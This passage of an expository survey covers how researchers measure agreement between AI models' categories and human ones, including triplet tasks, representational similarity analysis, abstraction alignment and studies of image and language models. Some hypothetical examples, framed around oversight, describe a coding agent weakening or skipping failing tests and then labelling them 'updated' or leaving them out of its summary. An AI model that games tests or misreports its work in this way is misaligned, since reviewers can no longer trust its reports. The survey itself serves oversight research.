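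Rosenberg and Hirschberg combine homogeneity (*h*) and completeness (*c*) into a weighted average, (1 + *β*)*hc* / (*βh* + *c*). With *β* = 1, both models score 0.67. An overseer who cares more about homogeneity can lower *β*. At *β* = 0.25, the coarser model scores 0.56 and the finer one 0.83.

They also criticise measures that match each of a model's categories to the closest human one and count only the members that fit. In their example, every category has three members that fit and two that don't. The V-measure is 0.39 if those two come from the same wrong category and 0.14 if they come from different ones, because the mistakes are then less predictable. A matching measure gives both cases the same score.

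### The odd-one-out task

Many systems never sort cases into named categories, and people find it hard to list all the categories they use. Researchers can instead ask which things seem alike. In the *triplet odd-one-out task*, a person sees three objects, such as the suit, flamingo and car in *VICE* (2022), and picks the one least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) lists two advantages of this task over rating similarity on a scale: people don't have to interpret the scale in the same way, and they don't have to put a number on how similar two things seem.

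Researchers can calculate a neural network's choice in the same task from its internal activations, so the network doesn't have to understand the question. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) describes the calculation for an image model. The model's second-to-last layer represents each image *i* as a list of numbers, *z*ᵢ. To get the similarity of two images, researchers multiply their lists entry by entry and add up the results, so *S*ᵢⱼ = *z*ᵢᵀ*z*ⱼ. The two most similar of the three images form a pair, and the remaining image is the model's odd one out.

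Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time, and disagreement between people limits how high even an ideal model can score. If 60% of people pick the flamingo, 30% the car and 10% the suit, a model that always picks the flamingo will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, which is the highest rate possible. The corresponding maximum across triplets is called the noise ceiling. For THINGS, a widely used collection of object images, it is 67.22%, give or take 1.04 points. A model that scores 60% is therefore about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

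The ceiling on a model's agreement with people is higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. In the flamingo example, two random people choose the same object with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%. A model that always gives the most popular answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, so agreeing with people more often than they agree with each other is a weaker achievement than it sounds.

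Some studies avoid the ceiling by comparing the model with a majority vote. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tests language models on 2,555 word triplets, using judgements from 1,322 people and at least 17 judgements per triplet. In this version, one word is the anchor and people decide which of the other two is closer to it. A model could match every majority, so the maximum score is 100%, and guessing scores 50%. But a triplet on which people split nine to eight counts as much as one on which they all agree.

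The choice of triplets also determines how much the task reveals about narrow categories. Suppose the eight items are two examples each of two dog breeds and two makes of car. In 48 of the 56 possible triplets, two items come from one broad group and one from the other, so a model that distinguishes only dogs from cars answers correctly. The other eight triplets contain only dogs or only cars, so the answer depends on breed or make, and the same model has a one-in-three chance of getting each right. If people always answer according to these categories, the model's expected score is (48 + 8/3) / 56, or about 90%.

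### Comparing two tables of distances

*Representational similarity analysis*, which neuroscientists developed for brain activity, compares all the distances at once. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic object as a square table with one row and one column per stimulus, where each entry is the dissimilarity between the activity patterns that two stimuli produce. Dissimilarity is often measured as 1 minus the correlation between the patterns.

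The researcher builds one table for each side and then correlates their entries. *Representational geometry* explains that the researcher doesn't have to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit of a model, because both tables refer to the same stimuli. Human similarity judgements can fill one of the tables just as well as brain recordings can.

Most researchers correlate the ranks of the distances. If *u* and *v* list the distances from the two tables, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the score, known as Spearman's correlation, as

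*ρ*(*u*, *v*) = corr(rank(*u*), rank(*v*))

Two representations count as similar when they rank pairs of stimuli in the same order, from most to least alike. The exact distances don't matter, which is useful when one set comes from human ratings and the other from numbers inside a network.

The eight items from the previous example show what such a score can miss. Suppose people's distances are 0.1 within a narrow pair, 0.3 between the two pairs in a broad group and 1 between broad groups. The model's distances are 0, 0 and 1, so it treats all four items in a group as identical. Tied distances each get the average of their ranks.

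| Relation between the two items | Number of distances | People's distance | Model's distance | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same narrow pair | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Same broad group, different pair | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Different broad groups | 16 | 1 | 1 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

The average rank is 14.5. People's ranks differ from it by −12, −6 and +6, and the model's by −8, −8 and +6. The products of the matching differences add up to 1,344 over all 28 distances. The squared differences add up to 1,440 for people and 1,344 for the model, so the correlation is 1,344 / √(1,440 × 1,344), or about 0.97, even though the model draws no narrow distinctions.

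Part of the problem is how Spearman's correlation handles ties. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) recommends another rank correlation, Kendall's *τ*ₐ (tau-a), when models predict ties, because it does not favour simplified models with few distinct distances. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) likewise treats *τ*ₐ, or a version of Spearman's correlation without the usual tie correction, as necessary in such cases.

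*τ*ₐ is the number of pairs of distances that the two sides order the same way, minus the number they order in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. The 28 distances make 378 pairs. People order 224 of them and treat the rest as ties, so a perfect model would score 224/378, or 0.59. The broad model orders 192 of those 224 correctly and none wrongly, so it scores 0.51.

That is lower than 0.97, but still 86% of the best possible score, because most of the comparisons involve the difference between broad groups. The clearest test uses only the 12 distances within the groups. The model's distances there are all 0, which leaves nothing to rank, so *τ*ₐ is 0 and Spearman's correlation is undefined.

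### Looking past the largest differences

The same difficulty arises in brain research. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, point out that representational similarity analysis and similar methods weight each dimension of a representation by its variance across stimuli. A few high-variance dimensions therefore dominate the result. As a hypothetical example, if two representations match perfectly on a broad dimension with variance 1 and not at all on a narrow one with variance 0.04, their variance-weighted average match is 1/1.04, or about 96%.

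Gauthaman and colleagues instead measure agreement separately for each dimension. They used scans of people's brain activity while each person viewed about 10,000 photographs. After rotating one person's responses to line up with another's, they ranked the dimensions by variance and calculated, for the dimension of rank *k*,

*r*ₖ = (covariance between the two people) / √(variance in the first × variance in the second)

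They estimated all three quantities on photographs they had not used for the alignment, so that accidental matches would average out to zero. People shared many more dimensions than the conventional methods had detected. This shows that a single overall score can miss agreement as well as disagreement. It doesn't show that people share narrow concepts, because a low-variance dimension need not correspond to a narrow category.

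*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) identifies which dimensions of a person's brain responses recur when the person sees the same image again, then checks which of these a vision model can predict. Models with nearly identical overall accuracy differed in which dimensions they could predict.

These measures also depend on which set is used to predict the other. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports how well a model's units predict the responses of neurons and how well the neurons predict the model's units. If a model contained everything in the brain recordings plus a lot of unrelated detail, its units would predict the neurons well, but the neurons would predict its units badly.

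The paper also corrects for noise in the recordings by dividing each correlation by the geometric mean of the two sets of measurements' reliabilities. If the correlation is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.75, and the share of variance explained (the squared correlation) rises from 36% to 56%. This correction serves the same purpose as a noise ceiling.

### Checking a model against a human hierarchy

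Distances show that a model confuses certain things, but not whether people would find the confusion reasonable. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare a model's uncertainty with an explicit hierarchy of human concepts. They assume that a model tends to confuse concepts it treats as similar, so a model that shares people's broad categories should confuse apples with other fruit more often than with motorcycles.

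Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a hierarchy that people already use, such as a dictionary of word relations or a medical classification.
2. Match each of the model's possible answers to a concept in the hierarchy.
3. Give the model a case and assign each of those concepts the probability the model gives to that answer.
4. Working up from the narrowest level, add the values of each concept's children to its own. "Flower", for instance, receives the combined probability of poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower.

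Boggust and colleagues then calculate three measures over many cases. *Abstraction match* is the average amount of entropy that disappears one level up:

Match = average over cases of [ H(values at the narrow level) − H(values at the broad level) ]

If a model gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 2 × 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.37 bits. If all three classes are kinds of tree, the model gives "tree" a probability of 100%, and the entropy one level up is zero. If the three classes have different parents, the probabilities one level up are still 60%, 20% and 20%, and the entropy stays at 1.37 bits.

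Uncertainty can also lie partly within coarse categories and partly between them. If a program that labels test edits assigns 60% to "loosened", 20% to "disabled" and 20% to "corrected", then grouping the first two as "weakened" and the third as "sound" gives 80% and 20%. The entropy falls from 1.37 bits to 0.72. The difference, about 0.65 bits, is uncertainty about how the test was weakened, and the remaining 0.72 bits is uncertainty about whether it was weakened at all.

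*Subgraph preference* is the share of cases in which the highest value in one part of the hierarchy exceeds the highest value in another. It can measure, for example, how often a model ranks a narrow answer above a broad one.

*Concept co-confusion* measures how often a model divides its probability between two concepts. It is the total entropy of the two values over all cases, divided by what the total would be if every case were split evenly. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 contribute 0.97 to the average, while 0.1 and 0.9 contribute 0.47.

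### Three case studies

Boggust and colleagues first tested a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes grouped into 20 broader categories. In nearly half of its decisions, the model's prediction was concentrated in one class or one broad category. These decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes, so most mistakes were more serious than confusing two neighbouring classes. In half of the mistakes, the prediction was spread across at least four unrelated concepts.

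The measure varied widely between categories. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up to the broad category "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty. The reduction was much smaller for "medium mammals" and for one of the two groups of vehicles. This is partly because the hierarchy gives every broad category exactly five members and splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups.

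In another example, the model's prediction was split between shark, whale and dolphin. Under the hierarchy, this is partly misaligned because a shark is a fish, but a person judging blurry pictures might well group all three together. A low match can mean that the hierarchy groups things differently from the way people would for the task.

The second study involved three language-model researchers and five models that were already old in 2025, including BERT and GPT-2. An existing benchmark tested whether a model preferred a single specific answer to a single general one, such as Alberta or Canada as the location of a ski resort. One version of BERT preferred the specific answer for 72% of occupations, 42% of locations and 57% of birthplaces. When Boggust and colleagues compared all the narrower answers with all the broader ones, the figures rose to 82%, 97% and nearly 100%.

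The new figures are harder to interpret than they look because the measure compares the highest value on each side, which gives the side with more candidate words an advantage even if the model has no preference. The same problem affects a comparison in which that version of BERT preferred a correct occupation, at any level, to all the incorrect ones only 1% of the time.

Individual cases were more informative. One model completed a sentence about the musician Push Button with "photographer" when the right answer was "composer", but it had assigned all its probability to kinds of artist. A researcher suggested that a model could output the narrowest concept that passes a chosen confidence level, in this case "artist". The researchers also found confusions with no obvious explanation, such as lawyer with painter, and suspected that the training data caused them.

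The third study examined a dataset instead of a model. MIMIC-III contains hospital notes that medical coders have labelled with codes for diseases and procedures, and developers use it to train systems that assign these codes. Two professional coders and two managers from national health organisations compared the labels on 3,372 sets of notes with ICD-9, the World Health Organization's hierarchy. The version they used has 21,116 concepts. Each concept's value was the number of a note's codes that fell under that concept in the hierarchy.

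The experts accepted some frequent combinations, such as endocrine disease with high blood pressure, because patients with diabetes often have both. They worried about how often codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions appeared together. They explained that a good coder would ask the doctor for more information and choose a specific code. A system trained on these labels could learn to use the vague codes by default. It would then score well against the dataset but miss the distinctions that insurers and statisticians need.

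The finding also pointed to a weakness in the hierarchy. When the World Health Organization replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10, it made the codes more specific, which partly addressed the overuse the experts had noticed. That revision came before the study, so the fault was already known. Finding it again is decent evidence that the method can detect such faults, but doesn't show that it would find new ones. The two studies with experts had only seven participants in total, and Boggust and colleagues did not compare their method with any other.

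The method depends on a model's uncertainty, so it reveals little about a model that is confidently right. It also can't distinguish a small confident mistake from an absurd one, because a model that puts all its probability on one wrong answer has an entropy of 0 at every level, and therefore an abstraction match of 0. The hierarchy treats membership as all or nothing, so a wolf counts as a dog as fully as a schnauzer does.

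### What to ask of a score

An overseer should know which level of detail a reported agreement score applies to before relying on it. Testers can choose cases that isolate each level. For the *Levels* dataset, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) collected odd-one-out judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet: those that required broad distinctions, those that required subtle distinctions within a category, and those that tested where one category ends and another begins. Scoring each kind separately prevents success on the broad triplets from hiding failure on the others.

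The mix of cases affects the result even at a single level. If one test edit in 100 is weakened and the agent calls them all "updated", the reviewer loses only 0.08 bits of information per edit, because the reviewer was already nearly certain that each edit was sound. Bits measure uncertainty about the category and leave out the harm a mistake does, so an overseer also needs the expected loss from acting on the labels. Testing the agent on a sample with many more weakened edits than it normally produces also helps, as long as nobody mistakes the result for its everyday performance.

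Which direction to check depends on who has to understand whom. A reviewer who reads an agent's labels needs H(*O* | *M*) to be low, because it measures how much of the reviewer's own distinctions the labels leave out. H(*M* | *O*) matters when the reviewer gives instructions. If an agent separates loosened tests from disabled ones and is told only to "fix the weakened tests first", it has to decide for itself which kind to fix first.

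Finally, the overseer should ask whose judgements the system is being compared with. Boggust and colleagues note that doctors develop different categories through their training and experience, so a system could match an official classification, a hospital's habits or one clinician's view without matching the other two. Marti and colleagues found that people use even common animal words for several distinct concepts. A coding agent could agree closely with a panel of paid raters and still miss a distinction that only the engineers who maintain the tests would draw.

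## What measurements find for broad and narrow categories

Recent studies of how AI systems and people differ on broad and narrow categories measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. One found that image models had the most trouble comparing things from broadly different categories. Another found that language models roughly reproduced people's broad categories but missed much of the structure inside them. A third found that image models matched human judgements better after learning eight broad categories than after learning 1,000 narrower ones.

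### Comparing pictures at three levels

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025) tested image models on the Levels dataset of odd-one-out triplets, where guessing would score 33.3%. ViT-B and ViT-L had learned to classify labelled pictures, SigLIP to match pictures with text, CapPa to write captions, and DINOv1 and DINOv2 to find regularities in pictures without labels. The researchers tested each model before and after training it further on simulated human judgements.

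| Distinction | Before further training | After further training | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: among broadly different categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Narrow: within one category | 46.0% to 57.7% (DINOv1: 62.9%) | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary: where one category ends and another begins | 70.4% to 93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before the extra training, ViT-B did little better than guessing on broad comparisons and scored 10 points higher on narrow ones. ViT-L scored 93.7% on boundaries. A model can therefore separate categories very well without placing related categories near each other. In ViT-B, for example, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the extra training, they lay closer to pictures of other animals.

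The researchers simulated the human judgements because real ones are expensive to collect:

1. They took a large image model as a "teacher" and adjusted its representations to predict 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about the 1,854 objects in THINGS. The teacher also learned how divided people would be over each triplet.
2. They used the teacher's representations to sort about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, into 500 clusters.
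3. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave to each answer.
4. They trained the other models to give the same probabilities.

This procedure may explain why broad judgements improved most. Every simulated triplet crosses a cluster boundary, and an average cluster covers two ImageNet categories, so the models were never trained on three pictures from one cluster. The human data used to build the teacher also had only one picture per object. DINOv1, which started with the best narrow score, did not improve on it.

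On broad triplets, people agreed with one another 61.9% of the time. A model could score higher than that because the researchers compared its answers with the majority's, as in the earlier flamingo example. On narrow triplets, no model reached even the human agreement rate.

The published numbers for ViT-L are slightly inconsistent. Its boundary score falls from 93.67% to 93.24%, yet the paper lists a gain of 0.62%. Its listed gains on broad and narrow triplets also imply starting scores below the ranges in the table. The discrepancies are too small to change the overall pattern.

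Other tests support the claim that the extra training made the models more like people. On broad triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The models also became better at classifying pictures from one labelled example per category in 32 of 40 comparisons, some of which used datasets of bird and flower types. Improving the broad relations therefore did not generally make the models worse at recognising narrow categories.

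The researchers acknowledge that their models ignore the context in which people judge similarity. Several of them also worked on *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), which studies this limitation. One of its triplets consists of pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart is like the dog because both pictures contain animals, and like the canoe because both show vehicles. When a picture of a deer accompanied the triplet, people chose the canoe as the odd one out, while a model that ignored the deer chose the dog.

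Born and colleagues calculate the similarity of pictures *i* and *j* in context *c* as

*s*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*_c *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ represent the two pictures, and the matrix *A*_c, which the model computes from the context picture, sets how much each feature counts. In an invented example, the features are "animal" and "vehicle", with values (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the canoe and (0.7, 0.7) for the cart. If both features count equally, the cart's similarity to each of the others is 0.7. If the deer picture doubles the weight of "animal", the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.4 and the canoe becomes the odd one out.

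Taking context into account raised accuracy by up to 15%. It helped both the original image models and the versions trained on simulated human judgements. A single score without a stated context can therefore miss a distinction that people draw only when they have a reason to.

### Learning from eight broad categories

Developers usually train image classifiers on many specific labels. In the preprint *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) studied what happens when the labels are much broader. To make the labels, they passed ImageNet's photographs through an existing network and found the main directions in which its representations varied. They split the photographs at the median along the first direction, again along the second, and so on. Three splits give 2³ = 8 categories. Each label then carries at most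 3 bits of information, compared with about 10 for one of 1,000 equally common categories.

Mehta and Bonner trained new networks on 2 to 64 such categories and compared them with networks that differed only in learning ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They measured how well each network's distances between objects matched distances derived from the THINGS judgements. They used 370 of the 1,854 object concepts to choose the best layer of each network and the other 1,484 to score it.

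A network trained on eight categories derived from CLIP, a model that had learned from pictures and text, matched people better than the 1,000-category network. It also beat every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP and others that had learned from far more data. A network trained on broad labels still matched people better when it was trained on only 10,000 photographs and the 1,000-category network was trained on the full set of about a million. The pattern also held in three larger network designs.

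Having few categories was not enough. When Mehta and Bonner based the labels on raw pixel values, which reflect properties such as brightness and contrast, the networks matched brain activity less well than an untrained network. Labels that combined three meaningful distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) worked much better. They also produced a closer match to human judgements than the 1,000 labels did, so the result does not depend on knowledge carried over from a network such as CLIP.

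The benchmark cannot show whether these networks draw narrow distinctions. It treats each object concept as a single item, so if "chair" is one of the concepts, the score does not depend on telling a kitchen chair from an armchair. The 1,484 concepts also form about 1.1 million pairs, most of them probably between different broad groups. A rank correlation over all the pairs can therefore be high even if a model misses the differences within each group, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.97.

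Mehta and Bonner also broke the results down by concept and by group, such as animals, food or vehicles. The eight-category network did better for 82% of concepts and, on average, in all ten groups. This breakdown doesn't isolate narrow distinctions either, because a concept's score depends on its distances from every other concept. A network can improve its score for "lizard" just by placing lizards far from vehicles and food. Mehta and Bonner themselves say that it clearly takes more learning to recognise many specific categories than a few broad labels can provide.

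Similarity to brain activity is no better a test of narrow categories. Networks trained on as few as eight categories were at least as similar to activity in high-level visual areas of humans and macaques as the network trained on 1,000. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that reducing a network to fewer than ten dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the human brain. A network could therefore probably lose much of its narrow detail without lowering its similarity score.

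### Whether broad labels erase narrow distinctions

A network trained only on broad labels may still separate narrower categories internally. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this with image networks that are now old. They merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. They then trained a network on the merged labels until it made no errors on the training pictures.

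Earlier research had found that, by this stage of training, a network's final representations of all pictures with the same label converge towards a single point. Researchers call this *neural collapse*, and it suggests that the representations lose all information except the label. Yang and colleagues found the five expected clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original categories. These remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

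To find out how much detail remained, Yang and colleagues split the pictures under each merged label into two groups, using only the positions of their representations. They then trained a simple classifier on those groups. After they matched the groups to the original names, the classifier identified the ten categories in new pictures with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The method relied on knowing that each label covered two categories, so someone who did not suspect a hidden distinction would not know how many groups to look for.

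The detail survived less well when the merged categories were alike. Yang and colleagues trained another network on the 20 official broad categories of CIFAR-100, each of which contains five related narrower ones. The network mixed bicycles with motorcycles, although it kept both separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. It also mixed crabs with lobsters. When they instead merged the same 100 narrow categories at random, the network kept them much further apart.

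A theorem in the paper has a similar limit. It proves that a simple network trained on four clusters of data, two under each label, keeps clusters with the same label apart, given enough dimensions and suitable settings. But the proof assumes that the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, which fits unrelated things such as airplanes and dogs better than similar ones such as crabs and lobsters. The choice of network also matters, since ResNet and DenseNet kept the narrow structure but VGG did not.

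Yang and colleagues also tried labels that were too fine. They randomly split each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories in two, so nothing in the pictures distinguished the two halves. Early in training, the network's representations formed ten groups, and traces of those groups remained after it had learned all 20 labels. Extra labels can make a network divide its training examples without giving it a meaningful distinction if the examples contain none.

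Training on broad labels is more likely to erase some narrow distinctions than others. Suppose a developer trains a network to label test edits only as "sound" or "weakened". The network might still separate deleted tests from tests with a larger permitted error, because the edits look different. It would be less likely to separate deliberate weakening from mistakes if both produce the same code. A distinction that the network keeps internally is not yet a shared category, because the network has no label for reporting it.

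The categories used by Mehta and Bonner fall between Yang and colleagues' random pairs and closely related groups. Each category groups pictures that an existing network represented similarly, but it contains hundreds of thousands of photographs of many different things. If Yang and colleagues' findings carry over, the newer networks should distinguish the very different things and confuse some of the most similar ones.

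Mehta and Bonner show that broad labels also change how a network arranges the information it retains. For networks trained on broad and specific labels, they rebuilt the representations from only the leading dimensions. When they kept few dimensions, the two networks differed in how well they matched the brain. The matches should have been about equally good if the broad-label network were simply a reduced version of the other.

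### Word categories inside language models

Language models learn how people use category names. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic human data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. The data come from Rosch's work and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's study of borderline cases, and include ratings of how typical each item is.

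For each item, Shani and colleagues extracted an *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model. They took some embeddings from the input layer, where surrounding words have no influence, and others from later layers. They then used *k*-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the items into as many groups as the human data contained.

The groups matched the human categories moderately well. Adjusted mutual information (1 for a perfect match) averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Larger models did not always score higher. BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), scored 0.60, which equalled or beat the scores of models 100 times larger.

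The models' embeddings generally matched human judgments of typicality only weakly. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so an embedding that reflects this should place "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Shani and colleagues correlated each word's similarity to its category name with human typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, and most models built to generate text scored below 0.15. The best result for BERT was 0.38. The layers that separated categories best also did worse on typicality than the input layers.

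The low correlations show only that one simple measurement, the distance between two words, does not recover typicality. The models might still have the information and use it in a way that this distance doesn't capture. Shani and colleagues could test only models whose embeddings are open to researchers, which excludes closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, so their figures can't be extended to the strongest current systems.

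Shani and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a category set with

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *β* × *D*

*I*(*X*; *C*) is the information that an item's category gives about which item it is, and it rises as the categories become finer. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category, and *β* sets how much that distance counts. A low *L* means a few compact categories cover the items. The groups taken from the models always had a lower *L* than the human categories.

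This comparison favours the models, because *k*-means forms its groups by making *D* small. People formed their categories without regard to a model's embeddings, so those categories should do worse on that part of the score. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between *L* and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This measurement is only weak support for their suggestion that human categories trade compactness for flexibility, though the suggestion may be right.

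Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked each of 77 open models roughly 35,000 questions about which of two things was more similar to a third. They used the answers to place 128 objects on a map for each model, then compared each map with one based on human judgements. They did not use the models' internal embeddings because, they argue, researchers have no general way to tell which part of a model carries human-like knowledge of meaning, which makes comparisons between different kinds of model unfair.

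Models that had received *instruction tuning*, extra training in following requests, matched people significantly better than models that had not. The number of parameters had little effect on the match. Instruction tuning also tended to bring members of the same category closer together and move different categories further apart. The study provides less evidence about narrow categories, because the researchers chose the 128 objects for their variety. Most of the questions probably compared things as different as a lion, a banjo and a car.

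### Asking language models directly

Researchers can also study closed models by asking them questions directly, but the results depend heavily on the question. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated three human experiments on abstract words, such as "justice" and "theory", with 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4.

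In the first experiment, each model listed four properties or situations associated with each of 293 nouns. The researchers sorted the responses into four types: physical experience, emotions and internal states, social life, and word associations. They measured whether models and people used each type for the same words. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.37 with people, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. The models relied too much on word associations and mentioned emotions and internal states too rarely.

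In a similar experiment with 236 abstract words, the highest correlation was 0.33 and the ceiling was 0.91. In both experiments, the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did not reliably do better. Another language model had sorted the responses, but when the researchers re-sorted those of three leading models by hand, the average score changed by only 0.014.

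In the third experiment, the researchers named 14 dimensions in advance, such as colour, emotion and morality, and models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to each. The best model reached a correlation of 0.76, close to the human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models generally did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can use these dimensions when asked about them, but do not bring them up as people do.

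The exact size of the gap in free responses is uncertain. The ceilings describe how closely the averages of two groups of people would match, so one person's four responses would also fall well short of them. In the first experiment, the models saw English translations of words that the human participants had read in German. These two issues are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the second experiment produced nearly the same result with different words and a different way of sorting the responses.

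Rosch's students showed a similar difference between knowing a distinction and mentioning it. They knew the names of most narrow categories but almost never used them. A reviewer may therefore learn more by asking a coding agent whether it changed any test's expected result than by asking it to describe its work. But the reviewer has to think of the distinction first.

Naming the categories does not always produce agreement. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 2,000 Reddit comments with one of 27 emotions or "neutral". Three to five people had already labelled each comment. The researchers collected 40 answers per comment from each of four fairly small models and compared their spread with that of the human labels.

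Agreement between people and models varied greatly by emotion. The correlation between how often people and models chose a label for a comment was 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude and 0.48 to 0.66 for love, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.05 to 0.18 for realisation. Models generally did better on emotions that people express with obvious words, such as "thank you" for gratitude, than on emotions like realisation, which a reader may have to infer from context.

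In a separate collection of sentences, people had rated emotion on continuous scales. The models' correlation with these ratings was 0.49 to 0.67 for pleasantness but only 0.19 to 0.34 for intensity. A model can therefore agree with people about the broad difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings and still be unreliable about finer differences.

Inoshita and colleagues also measured the overall difference between the human and model labels with *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The four models scored between 0.45 and 0.59. An older model trained on labels from the same Reddit collection scored 0.30, so training on examples of how people use the labels mattered more than general ability.

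Even a perfect model would not score 0 on this measure, because so few people labelled each comment. If the population is evenly divided between two emotions and three people label a comment, a model that reports the true 50–50 split would still diverge from those labels by about 0.09 on average. That effect cannot explain the whole gap, because on comments where every rater agreed, the four models still scored between 0.31 and 0.56, while the specially trained one scored 0.10.

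People and models also disagree about which everyday events are typical. In *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), both judged what is likely to happen in 2,354 everyday situations, such as how likely someone thanking their boss is to mean it, or to be in tears. Both are possible, so the task requires a finer distinction than plausible versus implausible.

Chi and colleagues tested ten models in 28 configurations and used *Cohen's kappa* to measure agreement, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Only GPT-5.4, when allowed to reason before answering, scored above 0.4 both on events meant to be typical (0.43) and on events meant to be atypical (0.51).

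Kappa can make agreement look low when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose people and a model each call 90 of 100 events likely, and they agree that 84 are likely and 4 are unlikely. They agree 88% of the time, but chance would produce 82%, so κ is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The scores therefore don't mean that the models were wrong about most events.

GPT-4o, a language model, wrote most of the events in Chi and colleagues' collection in pairs, with one event meant to be typical and the other less so. People rated the first event as more likely in 80% of the generated pairs, but most raters called the first event likely and the second unlikely in only 36%. This is partly because GPT-4o had been asked for a less likely event, not an unlikely one. Still, agreement about which of two events is more typical does not guarantee agreement about where "likely" ends.

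What an agent considers typical affects what it reports. Chi and colleagues note that people usually don't mention typical events, because listeners assume them. For the same reason, a coding agent that considers skipping a failing test routine might leave it out of a summary. A reviewer who considers it unusual would then take the omission to mean that no tests had been skipped.

### Why the results seem to conflict

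These studies of broad categories test two different abilities. To reproduce the categories in Shani and colleagues' data, a model needs to group chairs with tables and keep them apart from robins. The broad triplets in Levels depend on how people relate one broad category to another. Before its further training, ViT-L was nearly perfect at the first ability, finding category boundaries, but poor at the second, relating distant categories.

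"Fine-grained" is just as ambiguous. The narrow triplets in Levels test distinctions between members of a category, while typicality ratings test which members people consider the best examples. A model could tell every species of bird apart and still treat the penguin as the most typical bird. It could also agree with people about every boundary and disagree completely about typicality, as in this invented ranking of weakened tests, where 1 is the clearest example:

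| Edit | Reviewer's rank | Agent's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a failing test of a required feature | 1 | 2 |
| Skip a failing test | 2 | 4 |
| Replace the right expected value with the wrong output | 3 | 1 |
| Raise the permitted error until a wrong result passes | 4 | 3 |

The agent and the reviewer both call all four edits "weakened", so they agree perfectly about membership. But their rankings of how clear an example each edit is differ by −1, −2, 2 and 1, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 6 × 10 / (4 × 15) = 0. This mismatch may do no harm as long as the reviewer sees only familiar cases. However, the agent treats skipping a test as its least clear example, so it may not apply the label to a milder variant, such as skipping a test on one operating system.

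Image models and language models also learn about broad categories from different evidence. If a classifier labels lizards, dogs and ferns correctly, its training doesn't reward it further for placing lizards nearer to dogs than to ferns. Text makes these relations easier to learn because people describe both lizards and dogs as animals. However, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* suggests that language models may have a similar weakness, since predicting the next word mostly requires choosing among a few likely words.

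The paper offers some evidence for this from two models that handle both text and pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Levels, they did about as well as the better image models did before further training, or slightly better, but substantially worse than those models did afterwards. Newer models have replaced both, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

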